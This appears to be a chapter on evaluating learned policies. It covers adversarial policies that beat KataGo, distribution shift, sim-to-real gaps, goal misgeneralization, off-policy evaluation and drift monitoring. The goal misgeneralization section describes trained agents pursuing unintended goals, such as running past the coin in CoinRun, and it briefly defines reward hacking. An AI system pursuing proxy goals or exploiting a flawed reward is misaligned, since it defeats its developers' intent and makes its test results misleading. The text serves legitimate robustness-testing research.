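Lisý and Bowling built knowledge of poker into their attacker. A more general method is to train the opponent, much as adaptive stress testing trains a second learner to choose disturbances. As long as the policy under test stays frozen, training the opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning task, and its solution is the best response to that policy.

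In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat their opponents in two-player contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. The attackers beat them reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. An attacker could not tamper with its victim's observations, but those observations included the attacker's movements, which the victim's network handled badly. Further training protected a victim against a particular attacker, but repeating the attack produced a new attacker that beat it.

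OpenAI relied on people to find weaknesses in OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions by two games to none. Five days later, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI opened it to the public for four days of competitive games, to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. An overall win rate doesn't answer that question well, because one team that keeps winning with the same trick may barely change the rate across a great many casual games. OpenAI also counted a game as a win for the program if the people playing abandoned it. It is more useful to check whether the same team can win again in the same way.

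DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters, as Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents then trained against them. This may well produce a more robust policy, but beating the exploiters it trained against is weaker evidence of robustness than beating a new attacker.

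### How did a weak player beat KataGo?

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their failures might have come from a lack of ability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo also learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and before each move the program searches through possible continuations. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches.

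Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not give the attacker access to the network's weights. They trained the attacker as follows:

1. Freeze KataGo and start the attacker with a random network.
2. Have the two play each other, and train the attacker only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
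3. When the attacker searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early version of KataGo that does no search. Each time the attacker wins often enough, move to a later version or allow more search.

The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and beat the latest version in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own copy of AlphaZero, another self-play program, and noted that human players would have scored those games as wins for AlphaZero.

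Wang and colleagues removed this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to exploit a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Often that estimate collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

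Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search, visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rows are less certain than the others. The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

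The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. This is another circle, and no set of Elo ratings could describe all three results.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to human amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win no games against either program. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. In one of those wins he gave the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used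 the attack against several leading programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

### Did the defences work?

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half as much computation as its original training had used, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

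Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the developer's own defence, with about twice as much of this training or more. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type caused the problem.

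| Defence | Defended program's search, visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, so it was playing at very high strength in all of these defeats. The rows come from different attackers. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating a position. The others used variations on the ring attack. These variations look similar to people and are about equally easy for them to counter, but a program that had learned to handle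 some of them still lost to the next one.

The vision transformer also lost to a ring attack, even though it had trained only on its own games, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

Every defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo lost only a few percent of games to each of the eight earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding it. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Replaying an old attack after a repair tests only whether the repair works against that attack, so the tester has to train a new attacker against the repaired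 policy.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. Many more rounds might eventually make KataGo take too much computation to beat. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it was attacking, so the defences are still far from that point.

### What does a trained attacker measure?

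A trained attacker $\hat\pi_2$ is a legal opponent, so it can never do better than the best response:

$$v_1^* - J_1(\pi_1, \hat\pi_2) \leq \text{Expl}(\pi_1)$$

Researchers report the left side as approximate exploitability. It is a lower bound on the true value, and the gap between them depends on the attacker's design, its training budget and some luck.

An attacker's winnings can fall far short of the most a program could lose. When Lisý and Bowling let their attacker bet freely from the first round, it won only 0.76 big blinds a hand from Slumbot, about what Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. When they made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 3.76 from the same program, about five times as much. In another case, the attacker lost heavily to a program that an exact best response, limited to the same bet sizes, could have beaten.

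Timbers and colleagues had a similar failure in chess. Their attacker learned to beat an early version of a self-play program but not a later one, probably because the attacker never won a game and so had no success to learn from. The program still had weaknesses, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above its fifth difficulty level. One way around this problem is to train the attacker against weaker opponents first, as Wang and colleagues did when attacking KataGo.

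Testers can check an attacker on games small enough to solve. In Leduc poker, the method of Timbers and colleagues found 93% of a learned policy's true exploitability. They also compared it with Lisý and Bowling's poker-specific attacker in a larger poker game. Against a player who always calls, their method found 69% of the exploitability and Lisý and Bowling's found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, their method found 99% and Lisý and Bowling's found 65%. Neither attacker did better against both players, which is a good reason to use more than one and report the highest result.

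*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for very large groups of agents, does this with three attackers. The two weaker ones reached at least 94% of the strongest one's result. This agreement suggests that chance played a small part in training, but all three could have missed the same weakness because they learned in similar ways.

Even a falling estimate of exploitability is ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate attacker for each seat at the table. Against Solly's later versions, the attackers' winnings dropped to about 0.25 units a round. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or the attackers may have needed more training to keep up. Giving the attackers several times as much training would help to tell which, because higher winnings would show that the earlier estimate was too low.

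Researchers often don't report exploitability for the largest games. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it for small games such as Leduc poker, but compares programs head to head in Battleship and no-limit hold'em.

### Have recent superhuman programs faced such an attacker?

Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of their 40 pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their Stratego program, Ataraxos, against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They designed the match to give him a chance to adapt. He played 20 games over three weeks, knew that the program would not change in response to his play, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of his fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

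An earlier program, DeepMind's DeepNash, had a much easier test. It won 42 of 50 online games in 2022, but its opponents did not know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where players knew what they were facing, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine. The players there were also stronger, so that knowledge does not explain the whole drop in its win rate.

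Niemeijer's match is good evidence that an expert cannot easily find a reliable trick in 20 games. If he had found one halfway through, he should have won most of the rest. The match is weaker evidence against tricks that take longer to find, and finding KataGo's weakness took a great deal of computation.

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for it entirely by self-play, using four graphics processors for seven days. They then ran one frozen version on the public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

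The case for calling the agent superhuman rests on the official standings, ratings recalculated from all the ladder's games, the agent's own record, and its results against the two strongest humans and two earlier programs. None of these tests the agent against an opponent trained to beat a frozen copy of it. The best evidence on exploitability is a series of 256 games against the player the community regards as the best ever. The agent won 189, so this player did not find a way to win consistently even over that many games.

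A trained attacker might still find a weakness, since KataGo also learned by self-play and was far better than any human. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. If an attack took the same share of the original training compute as the one on KataGo, it would need about four days on one graphics processor.

### Does it matter if such failures are rare in ordinary play?

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a practice partner and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before they did. The ring attack hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to evaluate a normal game, and KataGo's high rating fairly reflects how it plays against people who are simply trying to play well.

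But opponents may stop playing in the ordinary way. Suppose a program loses one game in 1,000, and then one opponent in 100 starts using an attack that works 90% of the time. The program now loses about one game in 100, ten times as often as before. If winning earns money, more opponents will copy the attack.

How quickly that happens depends on how hard the attack is to discover and to copy. Discovering the ring attack took a copy of the program and the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. A good player needed only some game records to copy it. Keeping a program secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop the method on an open program and try it on a closed one, as people did with FineArt.

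An operator can also respond to attacks by watching its program's games and updating it quickly. Because training against a known attack takes few resources, a company that does this might accept a few losses in order to find each weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating while attackers are still learning. For something like a defensive weapon, however, even one loss may be unacceptable.

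Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest attacking strong programs in other games. They also suggest training methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, such as those behind the best poker programs. In other respects, Go programs should be easy to defend, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, the program is far better than any human, and people can explain the ring attack to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

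A tester can report two results for a policy that will face opponents: the policy's failure rate against a stated mix of ordinary opponents, and the win rate of the best attacker found, along with that attacker's training budget and access to the policy. Combining the two into one overall failure rate would require knowing how often opponents will attack, which depends partly on how well the attack works.

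## What is a test result worth after the environment changes?

A frozen policy's measured failure rate describes only the conditions of the test, no matter how precise the measurement is. A difference between those conditions and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. How much of the test result still holds after a shift depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

The delivery drone discussed earlier starts its direct route with six units of charge. A gust holds it in place on one move in ten, and it fails in 1.6% of flights.

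**New starting conditions.** Suppose the batteries age and one flight in ten now begins with five units of charge. The environment responds to the drone as before, so the failure rate for each starting charge still holds. The direct route fails in 1.6% of flights with six units and 8.1% with five, which gives a new overall rate of 2.2%. The tester can calculate this without another flight if the original tests included five-unit starts and recorded their results separately.

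If gusts become twice as common, the dynamics have changed and the failure rate for every starting charge is out of date. For a starting charge of six units, the failure rate rises to 9.9%. The tester has to run new flights or simulations.

**Changed observations.** Suppose the policy makes the drone recharge unless its voltage sensor shows six units, and the sensor starts to read one unit too high. The drone then sets out with five units and fails in 8.1% of those flights, although neither the wind nor the policy has changed.

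When two drones share an environment and the owner of the second installs a new program, the dynamics change for the first. Unlike a change in the weather, this change may be a response to the first drone. In the extreme case, the new program is trained to exploit the first drone.

### How a policy's own errors make things worse

One slightly wrong move can take a policy to a state unlike any in its training, where its next move is more likely to be wrong too.

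Suppose a policy strays from familiar states with a probability of one in 1,000 at each step. If it always recovers on the next step, it spends an average of half a step in unfamiliar states during a 500-step episode. If it never recovers, the average is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{500}\left[1-(1-0.001)^t\right] \approx 107 \text{ steps.}$$

Doubling the episode to 1,000 steps more than triples this, to 368.

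Policies that learn by copying recorded demonstrations are especially vulnerable to their own mistakes, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into the situations those mistakes create. Reinforcement learning gives some protection, since the policy trains on the results of its own actions. But a change in the wind or the sensors can lead to mistakes the policy never made in the training environment. A tester can check for this by starting some episodes slightly off course and measuring how often the policy recovers.

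### How far can a success rate move?

It is possible to put a limit on the damage if the environment changes only a little at each step. Suppose that for every state and action, the old and new probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\left|p_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)-p_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

The two sets of probabilities then have at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their total in common. Now imagine running the same policy in both environments side by side, with the same starting state and the same random choices by the policy. As long as the two runs are in the same state, we can draw their next states so that they match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that they match for all $T$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. Matching episodes have the same outcome, so the success rates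 $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ can differ only because of the rest:

$$\left|P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}}\right| \leq 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With a change of one part in a thousand per step ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) and $T = 500$, the success rate can fall by at most 39 percentage points. A policy that succeeded in 95% of tests could therefore succeed in only 56% of episodes after the change.

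*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same shrinking overlap and uses it to bound the error in a policy's expected return. Earlier proofs added up the error from every step, which would give a bound of 50 points here and 100 points after 1,000 steps. Lobel and Parr track how much probability the two environments still share, so their bound never exceeds the largest possible error.

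They also show that their limit cannot be improved without further information. In their example, the system stays in a good state forever in one environment, but in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a bad state it can never leave. If success means ending in the good state, this example reaches the success-rate limit exactly.

A change in starting conditions counts only once. If the starting probabilities differ by at most $\delta$, the limit becomes $1-(1-\delta)(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and a $\delta$ of 0.001 raises the 39-point limit by less than a tenth of a point. A change in observations can alter the policy's choice at every step, so its effect accumulates like that of a change in dynamics.

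For the toy drone, the limit is far too pessimistic. Doubling the chance of a gust from 10% to 20% makes $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which gives a limit of 47 points over six moves. The failure rate rises by only 8.3 points, because the drone can still land after two gusts. The formula also applies the largest difference at any state to every step, even if the policy spends most of its time in states where nothing has changed. And it treats every difference as harmful, although some may help.

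The actual result is close to the limit when errors are irreversible and all make failure more likely. If a simulator leaves out a one-in-1,000 chance per step that a walking robot falls, the real robot will fall in 39% of 500-step episodes. An opponent can also bring the result closer to the limit by steering the policy toward the states where the change lowers performance most.

For physical systems, the formula may give no useful limit. If a simulator with no randomness places a drone one millimetre from where the real one would be, total variation treats the two positions as completely different and $\varepsilon$ is 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a better proof cannot remove the dependence on episode length, so improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator. Engineers usually run the same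 policy in the simulator and on the real system and compare the results.

### How large is the gap between simulator and reality?

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) made this comparison with a low-cost robot arm. He built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of one particular arm and its surroundings, and used it to test policies on tasks such as placing one object between two others. Five policies, none trained on data from the real arm, then ran on it with their weights unchanged. Four had learned from simulated demonstrations, and the fifth was a language-model agent that wrote code to control the arm.

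The simulator ranked all five policies in the same order as the real arm did, but it overestimated every policy's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. A random guess would have a one in 120 chance of matching that order, so the simulator's results are clearly useful for telling which policies are better. The order of the best two is less certain, because on the real arm the language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes and a learned policy in 24 of 45, a difference that could easily be luck. The real tests also took place in a room that the policies had not seen in training, which may explain some of the simulator's overestimate.

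Other simulators underestimate real success rates, so subtracting 20 points from every simulated result would not correct the error. *F4R* (2026) tested 24 policies in simulation and in real trials, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two success rates. One policy for hanging up a cup succeeded in 80% of real trials but only 20% of simulated ones, while a policy for picking up fruit succeeded in 20% of real trials and 25% of simulated ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but scored 34% and 64% in simulation. A developer who trusted the simulator would have preferred the second policy, even though both did equally well in the real trials.

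All those policies learned from demonstrations or, in one case, used a language model. The gap can be much larger for a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a clean simulation. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained an agent on simulated Atari games, then had it play the same games on a separate computer through a camera and an emulated keyboard. Its score dropped by 11.6 times the human-level score. An agent trained directly on the physical setup reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps, so the task was learnable there.

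A few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this by running some test conditions both ways. In its simplest form, the method adds the average difference between paired results to the average simulated result:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{real}_i-\text{sim}_i\right)$$

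Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials and 60% of real ones, and the tester can run only 50 trials both in simulation and in reality. Using the 50 real results alone, the standard error is 6.9 points. If the simulator's only mistake is to pass trials that fail in reality, and this happens in 20% of all trials, correcting the simulated success rate with the paired results reduces the standard error to about 5.8 points. If the simulator wrongly passes 30% of all trials and wrongly fails 10%, the average gap is the same but the standard error rises to about 8.6 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator or give it less weight. The correction therefore saves much real testing only if the simulator gets individual trials right. The paired trials must also represent the conditions of use.

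### Does a policy work on levels it has not seen?

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI built to study this question. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train a policy on some and test it on others that follow the same rules. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. With small training sets, the policies did much better on familiar levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

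They also trained policies on a fixed sequence of levels, where a policy had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, the policies became competent at the first several levels. Performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order. A test on the original sequence alone would have shown steady progress, even though the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

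The difference between training and test scores is called the generalization gap. The Department of Defense, in its guidebook, asks testers to look for gaps in training data coverage, but even a well-chosen set of new levels can give a misleading result. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained policies with random play on eight ProcGen games. In the maze game Heist, longer training raised the score on familiar levels to 6.9, about twice the random score, but the policies still did no better than random play on new levels.

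The result also depended on how the policy chose its actions. In Miner, the trained policies scored 5.9 on new levels when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities. When the same policies always took their most likely action, they scored 0.6, about half the random player's 1.2. This may be because a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation can get stuck repeating a mistake, while some randomness eventually gets it out. In Fruitbot, however, always taking the most likely action scored better.

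Betten and colleagues made their test cases repeatable by having the policy take its most likely action. Keshari's results show that this can mean testing a different policy from the one developers intend to deploy, so the rule for choosing actions should be the same in testing and in use.

### The coin that moved

A policy may also handle a new level skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. In the Procgen game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a policy on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

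The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But "go right" and "get the coin" called for the same actions on every training level, so the training reward did not favor either one. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a reward that describes the goal badly.

The success rate alone can hide that a policy is pursuing an unintended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a policy trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. To find out what the policy is pursuing, a tester needs levels where the intended and unintended goals lead in different directions, and a comparison policy that ignores the intended goal.

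Langosco and colleagues found similar failures with other cues. They trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the reward came from opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the policy collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

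More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a policy to find it anywhere.

Those small percentages do not apply to every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced policies with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

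Their explanation also applies to test sets. If only 1% of levels separate the two goals, a policy that fails all of those levels can still succeed in 99% of training levels, and training may stop there. A test with the same mix of levels will also show 99% success. If every level the policy meets after deployment separates the goals, it may fail them all.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on levels with high regret, meaning those where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return:

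$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. A policy that runs to the wrong place has high regret on the levels that reveal its mistake, so the method trains it more on those levels. This provably prevents the failure if both the policy and the search for levels are close enough to ideal. In practice it helped in most cases, but one version did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in that game, so the method underestimated how much better the policy could have done.

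Language-model agents also gain less from training when the environment changes. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model separately in each of five environments, including a shopping site and a household simulation. On average, its score rose by 41 points in the environment it trained in and by 3 points in the others. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning often lowers performance outside the training domain. These results come from small numbers of training environments, and Xi and colleagues found a better overall balance when they trained on a mixture.

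### Can old logs be used to evaluate a new policy?

Operators often have thousands of recorded episodes from the policy already in use, and they would like to know how a new one would have done before letting it act. Estimating this from the old policy's logs is called off-policy evaluation. It uses the same idea as importance sampling, except that the weights correct for a change of policy instead of a change in conditions:

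$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

$G_i$ is the return of logged episode $i$. An episode gets a large weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take the same actions. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator, so they cancel and we don't need to know them. But they cancel only if the environment has stayed the same, so we can't use last year's logs to estimate how a new policy would handle this year's wind if the wind has changed.

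The difficulty is that $w_i$ is a product over every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the first about 66% of the time. The weight for one step averages 1, and its second moment (the average of its square) is about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the second moments multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$$

After 100 steps, a million logged episodes provide only about as much information as 73 episodes run with the new policy. The median importance weight is about 0.005 even though the average is 1, so a few episodes with very large weights determine the estimate. If the logs contain none of these episodes, the estimate may look stable and still be badly wrong.

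Researchers have several ways to reduce this instability, each with its own drawback.

| Remedy | What it does | What it assumes or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each reward only by the actions before it | Leaves out ratios from later steps | Does not help when the only reward comes at the end |
| Divide by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ | Keeps the estimate within the range of logged returns | Adds a bias that shrinks as the logs grow |
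| Cap the largest weights | Stops one episode from dominating | Gives too little weight to behavior that the old policy rarely showed |
| Learn a model of the environment and run the new policy in it | Avoids weights altogether | The model must be accurate wherever the new policy goes |
| Correct a model's estimate with weighted data (doubly robust estimation) | Applies the weights only to the model's errors | Needs either correct action probabilities or an accurate model, and stays noisy if the model is poor |
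| Weight states by how often each policy visits them | Replaces the long product with one ratio | The recorded state must contain everything relevant, and the ratio must be learned accurately |

The success-rate limit also applies to the fourth remedy, because a learned model is another imperfect simulator. Lobel and Parr note that limits of this kind are often a key step in showing how accurate estimates from such models are.

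No remedy can supply evidence about actions that the old policy never took. If a drone always flies the direct route, its logs contain nothing about the sheltered one. This problem is serious for frozen policies that always take their most likely action, because their logs contain only one action per state. An operator can have the policy occasionally try another action and record the probability of doing so, but this may be too dangerous where a wrong action could destroy the vehicle.

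### What carries over to a retrained policy?

A retrained policy may behave almost identically to the old one, but the old test results cannot show that.

Even retraining with a different random seed can give a noticeably different policy. Keshari trained six policies for each game. In Fruitbot, their average score on new levels was 22.9, with a standard deviation of about 1. In Bossfight, the average was 1.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, nearly as large as the average. The six policies used two slightly different network designs, which may explain some of the spread.

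More test episodes do not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose repeated runs produce policies whose success rates average 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A million episodes can establish that one policy succeeds 93% of the time, but the next run could produce one that succeeds 82% of the time. A developer who plans to release one frozen policy can ignore this spread and test that policy thoroughly, but one who claims that a training method is reliable, or who plans to retrain every month, has to test several runs.

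Earlier training can also affect behavior that later training seems to have replaced. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained many of them to find another. They tested 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects. The retrained agents still tended to favor features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change what the agent preferred.

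A test with only the new goal would miss this, because the retrained agent finds that goal. But the preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted, for about 90% of the other pairs, which object an agent would choose more often, so a tester can learn a good deal from a sample of pairs. Retraining also doesn't always cause problems. When Xi and colleagues trained language-model agents in one environment after another, the agents lost little of what they had learned earlier.

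The value of a test result is even harder to judge when the system keeps learning in use. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs point out in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* that a test of such a system describes it only at the time of testing. Repeating the test may give a different result because the system has learned from the first one.

### What can regression tests and drift monitors detect?

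A regression test reruns old test cases to check that an update has not broken anything. The National Academies call for testing each retrained model under both the earlier conditions and the new ones that prompted the retraining. The Department of Defense guidebook adds that regression tests for systems that keep learning must cover worst-case as well as average performance.

A fixed set of tests is good at detecting large, common losses. A run of 1,000 independent episodes will almost certainly expose a new failure that occurs in 1% of episodes, but it has only a 63% chance of exposing one that occurs in 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% between two versions, a tester needs about 2,300 episodes with each version, or fewer if both run on the same seeds and usually get the same result.

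The old tests provide little information about failures they don't cover, and they become less informative if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes. After an update, it therefore makes sense to search for failures again as well as rerun the old tests.

Drift monitors watch for changes in use. One standard method keeps a running score of how much better the recent data fit a changed environment than the original one:

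$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t)}\right)$$

For the drone, $x_t$ records whether a gust held it in place on move $t$. To detect a rise in the chance of a gust from 10% to 20%, the monitor adds 0.69 to its score after each move with a gust and subtracts 0.12 after each move without one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

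With a threshold that allows at most about one false alarm per 1,000 flights, this monitor would take roughly 40 flights to detect the change, and the operator would lose about four drones in that time. A similar monitor that watched only for lost drones would take roughly 70 flights and seven losses. Monitoring gusts, the cause of the losses, gives an earlier warning here because gusts are much more common than failures, but the operator has to know which cause to monitor.

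A monitor that checks only the weather will not detect worn propellers. One that compares each move with its predicted result could detect the change, but it could not distinguish worn propellers from a faulty position sensor. Monitors can also raise alarms about harmless changes. For example, snow may appear in the camera images for the first time while the policy still flies well.

The National Academies recommend sending the system's recorded data back for retraining once an alarm has shown that conditions have changed, but they note that military units in the field may not have the bandwidth to send it. Those units may have to retrain and retest locally, with less computing power and fewer specialists. In the meantime, the drone's operator can use the sheltered route, where the wind doesn't matter.

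## What has testing shown about learned driving policies?

Developers usually test driving policies in stages, because other road users react to the car and real streets contain things that no simulator includes. They start by running the policy against recordings of real traffic, then move to simulations in which other road users respond to it. Next, they test a real car on a closed track, where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. Finally, they test on public roads, at first with a safety driver ready to take over and later without one.

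A safety driver makes the results harder to interpret. When the driver takes over, nobody sees what the policy would have done next, so the developers have to estimate whether it would have crashed.

### Why does replayed traffic give wrong verdicts?

Suppose a recorded car is driving at 20 metres per second. Another car, 15 metres ahead in the next lane, is going at the same speed and cuts in after five seconds. A tester replaces the recorded driver with a policy that drives at 23 metres per second. After five seconds the policy's car has gained 15 metres and is level with the other car, which follows its recording and moves sideways into it. The test counts a collision, but on a real road the other driver would probably have seen the car alongside and waited.

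Replay can also hide a failure. Suppose the recorded driver had closed the gap, so the other driver stayed in lane. A policy that leaves the gap open would face a cut-in on a real road. The replayed car never cuts in, so the policy passes even if it handles cut-ins badly.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared replayed with reactive traffic and found that replay overstated the overall collision rate but undercounted the collisions that the tested car caused.

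A common way to make simulated cars react is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and its gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver wants, $s^*$ is a safe gap and $a$ is the car's maximum acceleration. If another car cuts in at half the safe gap while the car is at its desired speed, the last term is 4 and the car brakes at $4a$. If $a$ is 1.5 metres per second squared, the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. But the model controls only speed, so a simulated car that steers along a recorded path can still change lanes into the car beside it.

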